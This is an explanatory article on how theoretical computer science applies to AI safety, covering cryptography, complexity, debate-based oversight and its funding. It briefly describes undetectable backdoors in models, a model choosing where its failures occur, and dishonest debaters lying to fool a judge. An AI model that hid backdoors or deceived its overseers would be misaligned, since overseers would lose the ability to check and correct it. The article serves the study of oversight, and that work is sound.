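# Theoretical computer science in AI safety: contributions, formal questions and practical effect

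## What theoretical computer science studies, and what it can say about safety

Theoretical computer science uses mathematics to study which problems a computer can solve, how much time, memory and data a solution takes, and what changes when some of the parties to a computation are dishonest. AI safety studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through error, misuse or goals that differ from those their makers intended. The two fields had little to do with each other until about 2018. In May 2024, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson still described progress on safety as "almost entirely empirical" in *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, a talk at Oxford's Department of Computer Science, before going through a few places where theory might help.

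Roughly speaking, empirical researchers train a model, test it and fix what fails. Theorists instead look for a proof that a method works in every case that meets stated conditions, or a proof that no method can. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), such proofs could establish the conditions under which people or weaker AIs can supervise stronger ones, identify the cases where they provably cannot, and bound the errors that remain.

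### What makes a question formal

A formal question needs a definition of the property being studied and a model of who takes part, what each party sees and how much each can compute. Someone can then prove a theorem or find a counterexample that shows the definition is inadequate. Theorists who argue that AI safety could be made formal in this way cite the history of cryptography as a precedent.

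For centuries people judged ciphers by how baffling they looked. Barak's cryptography course notes, *CS 127*, describe three ciphers that were eventually broken. Mary, Queen of Scots, plotted against Elizabeth I in a cipher that replaced each letter with a symbol. Elizabeth's spies worked out the letters from how often each symbol appeared, and Mary was convicted of treason and executed. The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a keyword, was thought unbreakable for about 300 years, until Charles Babbage broke it in 1854. The German Enigma machine had in theory about 10¹¹³ possible keys, but the Allies read its messages by finding ways to avoid trying them all.

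Barak shows why several obvious definitions of a secure cipher fail. One requires only that an eavesdropper, Eve, be unable to recover the key. A "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted would meet this definition, because Eve learns nothing about the key. Another requires that Eve have almost no chance of recovering the message, whatever the message is. No cipher can meet this one, since an Eve who always guesses "all zeros" is right whenever the message is all zeros. If the definition covers only random messages, a scheme that sends the first half of every message unencrypted will meet it, because Eve still has to guess the second half. Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) adds the example of an employment contract, where a cipher might conceal every digit of the salary and still reveal whether it exceeds $100,000.

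In 1949, Claude Shannon found a definition that avoids these objections. It requires that seeing the encrypted message not improve Eve's chance of guessing the original. The one-time pad meets this standard. Sender and receiver share a key, which is a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. The message 01 under the key 11 becomes 10. Eve sees 10, but it could also have come from 00 (key 10), from 10 (key 00) or from 11 (key 01). All four keys are equally likely, so she learns nothing about which message was sent, however fast her computer is.

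It is a theorem that an encryption scheme can meet Shannon's definition only if the key is at least as long as everything it protects. If the key is shorter, Eve can decrypt with a randomly guessed key and get the right message more often than she would by guessing the message itself. Barak remarks that, under this requirement, every new online account would need a DVD full of random numbers sent by post.

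Cryptographers got around the problem by requiring secrecy only against eavesdroppers with limited computing time, rather than against every conceivable eavesdropper. In *On Trust*, a talk at OpenAI, Goldwasser (2024), one of the founders of modern cryptography, calls the resulting procedure a recipe: define the task, model the adversary, define security, build a method, and prove that it meets the definition under a clearly stated assumption. Goldwasser proposes applying the same recipe to machine learning, and RESI, a new institute that Goldwasser co-founded, bases its case on the same history.

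### Complexity theory: easy to check, hard to find

Limiting Eve's computing time requires a way to measure it. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. If it grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the problem takes polynomial time and counts as feasible. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the problem takes exponential time and counts as infeasible. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a machine performing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

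Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of factoring, whose difficulty much of the internet's security has depended on. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps by the method taught in school. The fastest known method for finding the prime factors of the product takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n. But anyone who has the factors can check them with one multiplication.

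The class NP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, however hard it is to find one. Solving Sudoku on grids of any size is an example. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Nearly all theorists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

PSPACE is believed to be larger still. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the running time is exponential. A typical problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A computer can try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory. But there seems to be no short certificate that would prove the win, because a winning strategy must contain an answer to every possible reply.

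### Provers, verifiers and oracles

When no short certificate exists, the checker can still ask questions. Theorists call the checker the verifier, who is honest and limited to polynomial time, and the other side the prover, who is powerful and untrusted. In Aaronson's example, Merlin, the prover, wants to convince Arthur, the verifier, that two networks of dots and lines, G and H, differ, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. With 10,000 dots, Arthur cannot try every relabelling. Instead, he secretly picks G or H by coin toss, shuffles its labels, shows Merlin the result and asks which network he started from.

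If the networks differ, Merlin can always tell which one was shuffled. This property, that a true claim can pass, is called completeness. If the networks are the same, the shuffled copy carries no trace of the coin toss, and Merlin is right only half the time, however powerful he is. After 20 rounds, a false claim survives with a probability below one in a million. Soundness means that a false claim fails, except with small probability, whatever the prover tries. Here it also depends on Merlin being unable to see the coin. An AI that could read its overseer's private files would defeat the same proof.

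A polynomial-time verifier who questions a single all-powerful prover can check any claim in PSPACE and nothing beyond it, a theorem written IP = PSPACE. This is relevant to safety because people will have to judge the work of systems more capable than they are. UK AISI describes one version of the oversight problem as a trusted but limited verifier questioning a stronger, untrusted prover. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, grew out of the same idea.

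A proof can follow a computer program step by step, but nobody has a program that decides whether advice is good. Theorists therefore treat a person's verdict as an oracle, a function that the parties can query but not look into. Some theorems, called relativising, hold for every oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise because, as Aaronson notes, the two classes differ for some oracles. The theorem therefore does not automatically extend to claims that depend on human judgment, and a version for AI oversight needs a new proof. Human judges also make systematic errors, and UK AISI's list of open problems includes how to prevent queries that exploit them.

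A similar distinction applies to the models themselves. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define black-box access as the ability only to submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, an attacker also has the model's architecture, weights and training data. Most users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama has its weights, and so has nearly white-box access. An auditor may have either, and theorems about what auditors can detect often depend on which kind they have.

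### Cryptography: a game against a limited adversary

Cryptographers can define secrecy with a game between an attacker, Eve, and an opponent. Eve chooses two messages of equal length. Her opponent picks one at random, encrypts it and gives her the result, and Eve guesses which message it was. The cipher is secure if no polynomial-time Eve can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Katz and Lindell give the general form of such definitions: "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break." The definition limits what Eve can compute and what she may see, but it assumes nothing about her strategy, because designers who tried to predict an attacker's strategy have often been wrong.

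Cryptographers win this game with a short key by using a pseudorandom function. A key k selects a function F whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks k and has limited computing power. To encrypt a message, the sender picks a fresh random number r, uses F(r) as a one-time pad, and sends r along with the result. The receiver, who also knows k, recomputes F(r) and uses it to recover the message. Because each message gets a new pad, a 128-bit key can protect far more than 128 bits of text.

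The proof that this works is a reduction. Suppose some Eve wins the game noticeably more than half the time. If we replace F with a truly random function, each message has its own one-time pad, and Eve loses her advantage, apart from the tiny chance that some r repeats. Checking whether Eve still wins would therefore distinguish F from a random function, which by assumption no efficient algorithm can do. All reductions work this way. They convert any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem that experts have tried and failed to solve, so, as Goldwasser points out, whoever breaks the scheme at least gets that solution in return.

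The roles can switch in AI safety, where the party with something to hide may be the model, or whoever trained it, and the limited observer may be the overseer. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* therefore calls for both protocols that provably expose hidden behaviour and impossibility results that show where monitoring must fail.

### Learning theory: what a sample guarantees

Learning theorists study a different gap, between the examples a system has seen and those it will meet. For example, a program can learn to filter spam by taking emails with correct labels and searching a fixed set of candidate rules for one that sorts all those emails correctly. Learning theorists ask whether that rule should be expected to work on new emails.

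A rule that fits every example will probably be right about most new emails, if the examples are random and the collection of candidate rules is not too large for the number of examples. A rule that misjudges one email in ten will almost certainly misjudge at least one of a few hundred random examples, so if there are few enough candidates, probably no bad rule fits every example by luck. The theory is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning because the rule is only probably a good one, and a good rule is right about most emails, not all.

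Aaronson points to two gaps in this guarantee that bear on safety. The first is that it applies only once someone has found a rule, and the search may be infeasible. For example, no efficient learner can predict the outputs of a secure pseudorandom function from examples, however much data it has, because doing so would distinguish the function from a random one. The second, more serious gap is that the guarantee assumes new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Aaronson compares the learner to a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems. The assumption fails for a language model whenever its users do something its trainers did not anticipate. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists this distribution shift as one way a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely elsewhere.

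### How to read a theorem about AI

A theorem's practical value depends mostly on three questions, and the easiest to get wrong is whether it concerns the worst case or the average case. A worst-case guarantee is stronger than an average-case one because it covers every input, including those an attacker picks. But a hardness result is weaker if it covers only the worst case, since an efficient algorithm may still solve nearly all the instances anyone meets even if none can solve every instance. Aaronson observed in 2011 that the problem of matching networks, from the Merlin example, was extremely easy in practice, although no one had a proven polynomial-time method for all cases.

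Average-case guarantees can also mislead. An error rate of one in a million means a thousand failures over a billion requests. Standard learning theory treats those failures as randomly distributed, but UK AISI warns that in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they occur.

The one-time pad is unconditionally secure, but nearly everything else in cryptography is secure only if some problem is hard, and such assumptions can weaken. Factoring is hard for ordinary computers as far as anyone knows, but Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could do it in polynomial time. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that American security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though without "an immediate and widespread threat". A British official confirmed the next day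 that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. When a reduction's assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer protects anything. In AI safety, the assumptions are often less well tested than the hardness of factoring, and some of them concern people or trained models instead of mathematical problems.

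It also matters whether the theorem is asymptotic, meaning that it describes only what happens as inputs grow without limit. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but fast at ordinary input sizes. Such extreme cases are rare, and polynomial time is usually a good guide to whether an algorithm is practical. But a method that makes a large language model a thousand times more expensive to run still counts as "efficient" in theory, and no company will deploy it. Goldwasser told the OpenAI audience that efficiency at scale often stops theoretical methods from moving straight into practice.

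Even a theorem that passes all these tests is about a model of the world. Engineers once put provably secure encryption on smart cards, and attackers recovered the keys by measuring how much power the cards drew. The proofs were correct, but their definition of security did not account for attackers who could measure power use. Impossibility theorems have the same limitation, which is sometimes useful. Shannon proved that short keys cannot give perfect secrecy, and cryptographers got around the theorem by requiring secrecy only against eavesdroppers with limited computing power.

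### From "secret" to "safe"

Definition is the most troublesome step of the recipe in AI. Secrecy concerns only what an observer can work out from a ciphertext. Mathematics can describe this fully, and one definition covers every message. But whether an AI's answer is safe depends on who asks, what they do with it and whose values count. Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026) says that even notions such as correctness and usefulness are "not algorithmically definable".

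Villa and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an assistant that answers "what is my next meeting?" with "the one which follows your current meeting". They assume a test, φ, that returns "true" for acceptable answers. They can then prove that separate checks for helpfulness and harmlessness combine as they should, but someone still has to supply φ. Much of the theory of AI safety avoids this requirement by studying narrower properties: whether a text came from a particular model, whether a judge reaches the right verdict on a claim that has a right answer, or whether two networks behave alike on almost every input.

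## How theorists came to work on AI safety, and who pays for it

One early route from theory into AI safety was through OpenAI. Paul Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and joined the company to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2021). His practical work included leading the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, according to METR (*Paul Christiano*). Companies later trained chatbots in much the same way, by having people compare a model's outputs and rewarding the kind they preferred. In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei drew directly on complexity theory to propose debate as a method of supervision.

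In April 2021 Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. According to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC had received a little over $260,000 by July 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. METR, which tests what AI models can do, began as an ARC project. Christiano later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and then returned to run ARC. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano.

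Christiano raised many of the questions that theorists now study in AI safety, in response to systems built by OpenAI and other companies. In September 2026 he also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, where he sits on the committee that oversees safety. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He still headed ARC in November, when Patel interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

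### Aaronson, Barak and the cryptographers

Scott Aaronson had spent most of his career on quantum computing. He had known people in the alignment movement since about 2006 but kept his distance. In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said this was because a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, and alignment seemed to have neither. Without either, he argued, researchers can't tell when they have taken a wrong path, and they may end up working on whatever the movement's leaders consider important. Language models such as GPT-3 changed his mind because researchers could experiment on them.

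Aaronson took leave to work at OpenAI in 2022, initially for one year and eventually for two. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, he recalled that the alignment team was most excited about debate when it recruited him, and wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could help with it. His best-known work from those years was instead on a hidden statistical watermark for AI-written text. Some colleagues in alignment told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about students using ChatGPT to write their essays.

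Aaronson now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving for a group at the University of Texas at Austin. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, filed the grant under "Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory". The group recruits doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows. It also advertises for problems, since Aaronson wants it to be "a sort of theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers. He admitted in the same talk that after a few years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do, only a collection of cases where their perspective had helped or plausibly could.

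Boaz Barak, the Harvard theorist who wrote the *CS 127* cryptography notes, joined OpenAI in 2024 and kept his professorship. In autumn 2025 he taught a Harvard course on AI safety, CS 2881, which gave computer science students a way into the subject without first joining a company or a movement. Barak has also worked on watermarks, as have Sam Gunn at Berkeley, Miranda Christ at Columbia and Or Zamir at Tel Aviv, younger theorists whom Aaronson names.

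The cryptographers around Shafi Goldwasser mostly stayed in universities. Goldwasser holds a chair at MIT, according to Fortune's *Shafi Goldwasser*, and in 2018 became director of Berkeley's Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Her group came to AI by asking what a dishonest party could hide, a familiar question in cryptography. In 2022 she, the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and other co-authors published a widely cited paper on backdoors that no efficient inspection of a model could find.

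### A public fund and the new institutes

Until 2025 a theorist who wanted to work on safety needed a job at a company, a place at a small nonprofit or an ordinary academic salary. On 30 July 2025 the UK government announced the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million led by AISI. Its backers included the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, the AI company Anthropic and two Canadian research bodies. Applicants could ask for up to £1 million per project and a share of £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Schmidt Sciences reported that Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, joined the advisory board.

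The fund's research agenda had sections on computational complexity, learning theory, cryptography, economics and cognitive science. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its reviewers shortlisted 101 and chose 60. By the time the winners were announced in February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Theoretical computer science gets only part of this money. Of the three projects AISI highlighted to show the range, one comes from two economists and their colleagues, one from Stanford researchers who study training algorithms, and one from LawZero, a nonprofit. In LawZero's system, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, much like a prover and a verifier.

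OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, gave $1 million for four Canadian projects, according to Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI developers have an advantage in research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds of research. It also wanted to support research that would matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. It said its money would not influence which projects the fund selected.

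AISI had promised to open another round in the summer of 2026. The Alignment Project has since closed to applications and is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

In June 2026, several people from the AISI team that ran the fund launched Sequent, which soon became Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Irving, AISI's chief scientist and Christiano's co-author on debate, leads Resolution. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, is another founder. The organisation planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and to use AI heavily in its own research. It hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million.

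Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, the whole Alignment Project comes to about $36 million, less than a quarter of that grant. Resolution offers salaries well above academic norms, which may help draw theorists out of universities. Its founders also saw a danger in this, because experienced researchers are scarce and other new organisations want the same people. Resolution does not currently plan to take on beginners who need much supervision.

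Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. RESI plans working groups, each with its own leaders, and a programme of visitors from universities and AI companies. Possible topics include verification, incentives, cryptographic mechanisms and law. RESI takes donations through a host charity, the Edward Charles Foundation, according to its fundraising page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*. Pure mathematicians have begun to organise too. In September 2026 the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

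### How few funders there are

Coefficient Giving supported ARC in its early days, pays for Aaronson's group and is so far Resolution's only funder. Relying on one grantmaker is fast. Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to first awards. But if that grantmaker loses interest in theory or judges a line of work badly, few others could replace the money.

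The safety community has already lost one large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which paid for a good deal of work on AI risk. In 2022 Aaronson thought of entering an essay contest run by the fund. Before he could, he recalled, the fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went from $15 billion to less than nothing in two days, and the fund disappeared with it.

More money may be coming, much of it from the AI industry. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock-market listing could bring an "enormous influx" of philanthropy. Stan (2026) likewise reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depended on two such listings. This is awkward for researchers who value their independence. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly so that they could more easily speak out if they found only obstacles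 to alignment. They would be less independent of the industry if their budget depended on its share prices.

### Different habits of publishing and proof

Theorists usually publish at conferences such as STOC and FOCS, where reviewers judge whether a theorem is new, correct and interesting. A theorem can be accepted there even if nobody uses it. Safety researchers often post their ideas on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, or on their employer's website, and readers start debating the ideas the same day.

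ARC publishes much of its thinking in online posts, despite its founder's training in theoretical computer science. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post on ARC's blog, Winer (2026) wrote that the two most recent public accounts of its agenda, one on the same blog and one on LessWrong, already lacked much of what ARC now considered central, though he said he was speaking only for himself. A theorist who wants to know what ARC is trying to prove has to follow posts like these, because a conference paper would give one result and little explanation of why it seemed worth proving.

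The two customs sometimes mix in odd ways. The Alignment Project published its call for academic proposals as a series of LessWrong posts about areas it thought the safety community "underrates". The founders of Resolution listed themselves alphabetically on their launch post, as theorists do, except for Irving, whom they put first because the forum would have delayed a post whose lead author had a newer account.

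Posting early lets other people start on a question months before a paper appears. But no referee has checked the argument, and a forum post does little for a young academic who needs publications to get a job. The new institutes have still moved towards sharing work early. Tsimerman's institute will sidestep peer review, Be Giant reported. RESI wants its members to share unfinished ideas, and promises to protect the credit and careers of junior researchers.

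Theorists and safety researchers also differ over what settles a question. Theorists rely on proofs and expect colleagues to look for holes in them. Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa looked for holes in the 2022 backdoor paper, and Aaronson thinks the technical problems they found call for further work. Safety researchers mostly rely on experiments, and Aaronson says they typically produce a paper "with a lot of bar charts". Theorists worry that a method that has worked in every test may fail on a much more capable AI, when it matters most, while experimenters distrust proofs about simplified models.

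### How a problem travels

The theorists and AI safety researchers who gain the most from each other tend to exchange problems. Christiano, for instance, suspected that when a neural network has a property that would be extremely unlikely in a random network, there must be a reason for it that someone could write down and check. ARC first stated this as a conjecture about random circuits, since random neural networks were harder to handle. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, then worked out which kinds of network the question makes sense for. They did not answer it, and Aaronson doubts that the conjecture is true, but he likes that it has an answer. UK AISI put ARC's version on its list of problems it would pay people to solve.

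Eric Neyman at ARC raised a second question, which was whether a record of a network's training would help people understand the network, and whether a short summary of that record would help as much. Aaronson restated this as a problem about functions and their inputs, with no mention of AI, and soon had a possible counterexample based on RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring.

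UK AISI does the same kind of translation on a larger scale in its call. In one problem, it asks whether a particular debate protocol needs an exponential-time algorithm or whether some natural assumption would allow a faster one. A complexity theorist could work on that for a year without having an opinion about superintelligence. Other problems are much further from mathematics. For example, AISI asks how to tell, in practice, whether several pieces of evidence from an AI are independent or all come from one source. A theorist would first have to decide what "independent" should mean.

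Resolution's founders want several fields in one building, partly because distance slows the exchange of ideas. They argue that if separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, there will be time for very few exchanges.

Translating a safety problem into mathematics can also leave out its most important part. OpenAI's alignment team wanted to verify something like "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and Aaronson suspects that expressing this mathematically is "like, 90% of the problem".

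## How two competing AIs can let a weak judge decide hard questions

Suppose a language model drafts a law several hundred pages long, in which a few phrases could change who holds power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but wrote New York State laws. The legislators who voted for them did not notice that the laws gave him enormous power. Expert lawyers would have to read the model's whole draft before anyone could trust it, and that would give the developers feedback on only one training example. People need to reward good work and reject bad work even when they can't fully check it, which researchers call the problem of scalable oversight. In complexity theory's terms, the people are the verifier and the AI is the prover.

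*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the usual training methods to complexity classes. If people can do a task themselves, they can show the AI how, which corresponds to P. If they can't do it but can recognize a good result, such as a simulated robot's backflip, they can reward good attempts, which corresponds to NP. But some answers have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI could point out the flaws, but its criticisms may be wrong too, and so may the replies to them. Debate lets this exchange continue until the two AIs disagree about something simple enough for the judge to settle.

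### The rules of the game

Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. That AI wins and the other loses. Developers would train both by having them play against each other, as Google DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaZero. After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate each time.

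Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure of the answer after each statement, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

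Alice and Bob follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that matters, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up her original answer. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a strong opponent will attack the weakest branch. If Alice survives that attack, the judge has some evidence about all the other branches. Similarly, an amateur can watch two professionals play one game of Go and learn something about which player is better, without understanding their moves.

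Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test, since it may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The claim becomes provable if we replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H. If H answers a question q with no help, it can solve the problems in P. If Alice may first make a statement x, the answer is yes when there is some x that makes H accept, which gives NP. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins when there is some x such that H accepts whatever y Bob chooses. Each further turn adds another "there exists" (∃) for Alice or "for all" (∀) for Bob:

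∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

Theorists have long known that any problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a number of turns that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. So for every such problem there is a judge H for which perfect play leads to the right answer. Debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can find the winner by trying every line of play in turn. Debate with a polynomial-time judge therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

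Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is false. She might say four from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split her three primes between 8–11 and 12–15. After four splits they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 15, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks it and finds it is 3 × 5.

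If the range runs up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 splits. The judge does some addition and tests one number, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and the theorem assumes he has enough computing power to find out. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect real AIs to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge's limited computing power need not limit which questions a debate can settle.

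### An experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few of its bright pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

Two debaters then saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They announced their digits and took turns revealing pixels, and the judge picked whichever of the two looked more likely. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the debaters revealed six pixels and on 85.2% when they revealed four.

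These numbers make debate look somewhat better than it was, because the judge chose among ten digits when working alone but only between two in the debate, though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. In a second version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. This is closer to a like-for-like comparison, and accuracy was still higher than the judge's alone, at 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Much of the gain in the first version therefore came from making the liar commit to a digit and from narrowing the judge's choice.

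The debaters were a search program rather than trained AIs. The program tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about a pixel. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest side couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a line.

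### Cross-examination

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges who didn't know the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes.

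Early debates fell well short of this, even with smart judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then made each round focus on one disputed part of the previous argument, but dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguity. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, and a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient.

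The team's solution was cross-examination. A debater can question separate copies of the opponent, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge any conflicting answers. A liar must then either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed account to challenge, or risk contradiction. People can only approximate this, for example by debating in teams of two. Developers can easily do it with a language model by running the same model again without the earlier messages.

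In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Alice can't show the judge such a solution, but her copies can answer questions about any part of it, and their answers will agree only if they all use the same solution.

The idea also gives a simple way to check an ordinary computation. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob can point to it. The judge will find no error in whichever step Bob picks if all of Alice's steps are right.

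### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the debate and the original input together, to be sure of the right answer. The debate itself can be any length.

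They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. Suppose Alice claims a circuit's output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate, either because its value doesn't follow from its two inputs or because it is the output gate and Alice has written 1 there. If the circuit has s gates, naming one takes log₂(s) bits. The judge reads those bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which makes log₂(s) + 3 bits in all. For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more.

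The same trick works on the judge's own computation. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge runs a polynomial-time program on the transcript, and this program can be written as a circuit. Alice can write out that circuit's values too, and Bob can point to a mistake. If the input has n bits and the judge's circuit has nᶜ gates for some fixed number c, the judge now reads only c × log(n) + 3 bits.

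The converse also holds. A judge who reads c × log(n) bits may choose each one based on the bits already read, but across all possible bit values these choices lead to at most about nᶜ places in the transcript. The debaters can leave out everything else, so the debate becomes polynomial in length. A table of the judge's next choice or final verdict in each case is also polynomial in size. Therefore the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log(n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is the main theorem. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a polynomial-length string of advice for each input length, and here the advice is the judge's table.

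Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum for any function that depends on every input bit. With fewer queries, the bits the judge might read couldn't cover all million. The proved maximum is about 63 bits if the judge's circuit has n³ gates for an n-bit input, which is still very little. A person would probably need to read more in practice, since one step of a legal or scientific argument rarely makes sense without its context. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would require as little reading as the theory predicts.

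Their bound is also connected to one of the hardest problems in complexity theory, proving that particular functions need large circuits. The best such bound they cite for a specific function, from 2002, is about 5n gates. Suppose someone proved that a judge needs at least log(n) + 6 bits for some problem in NP. Since log(s) + 3 bits are always enough for a function with a circuit of s gates, log(s) would have to be at least log(n) + 3, so the circuit would need at least 8n gates. Raising the known minimum by six bits would therefore be a breakthrough. It may also be impossible, if a judge needs very few bits for every function that computers can calculate efficiently.

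### When the judge is a person

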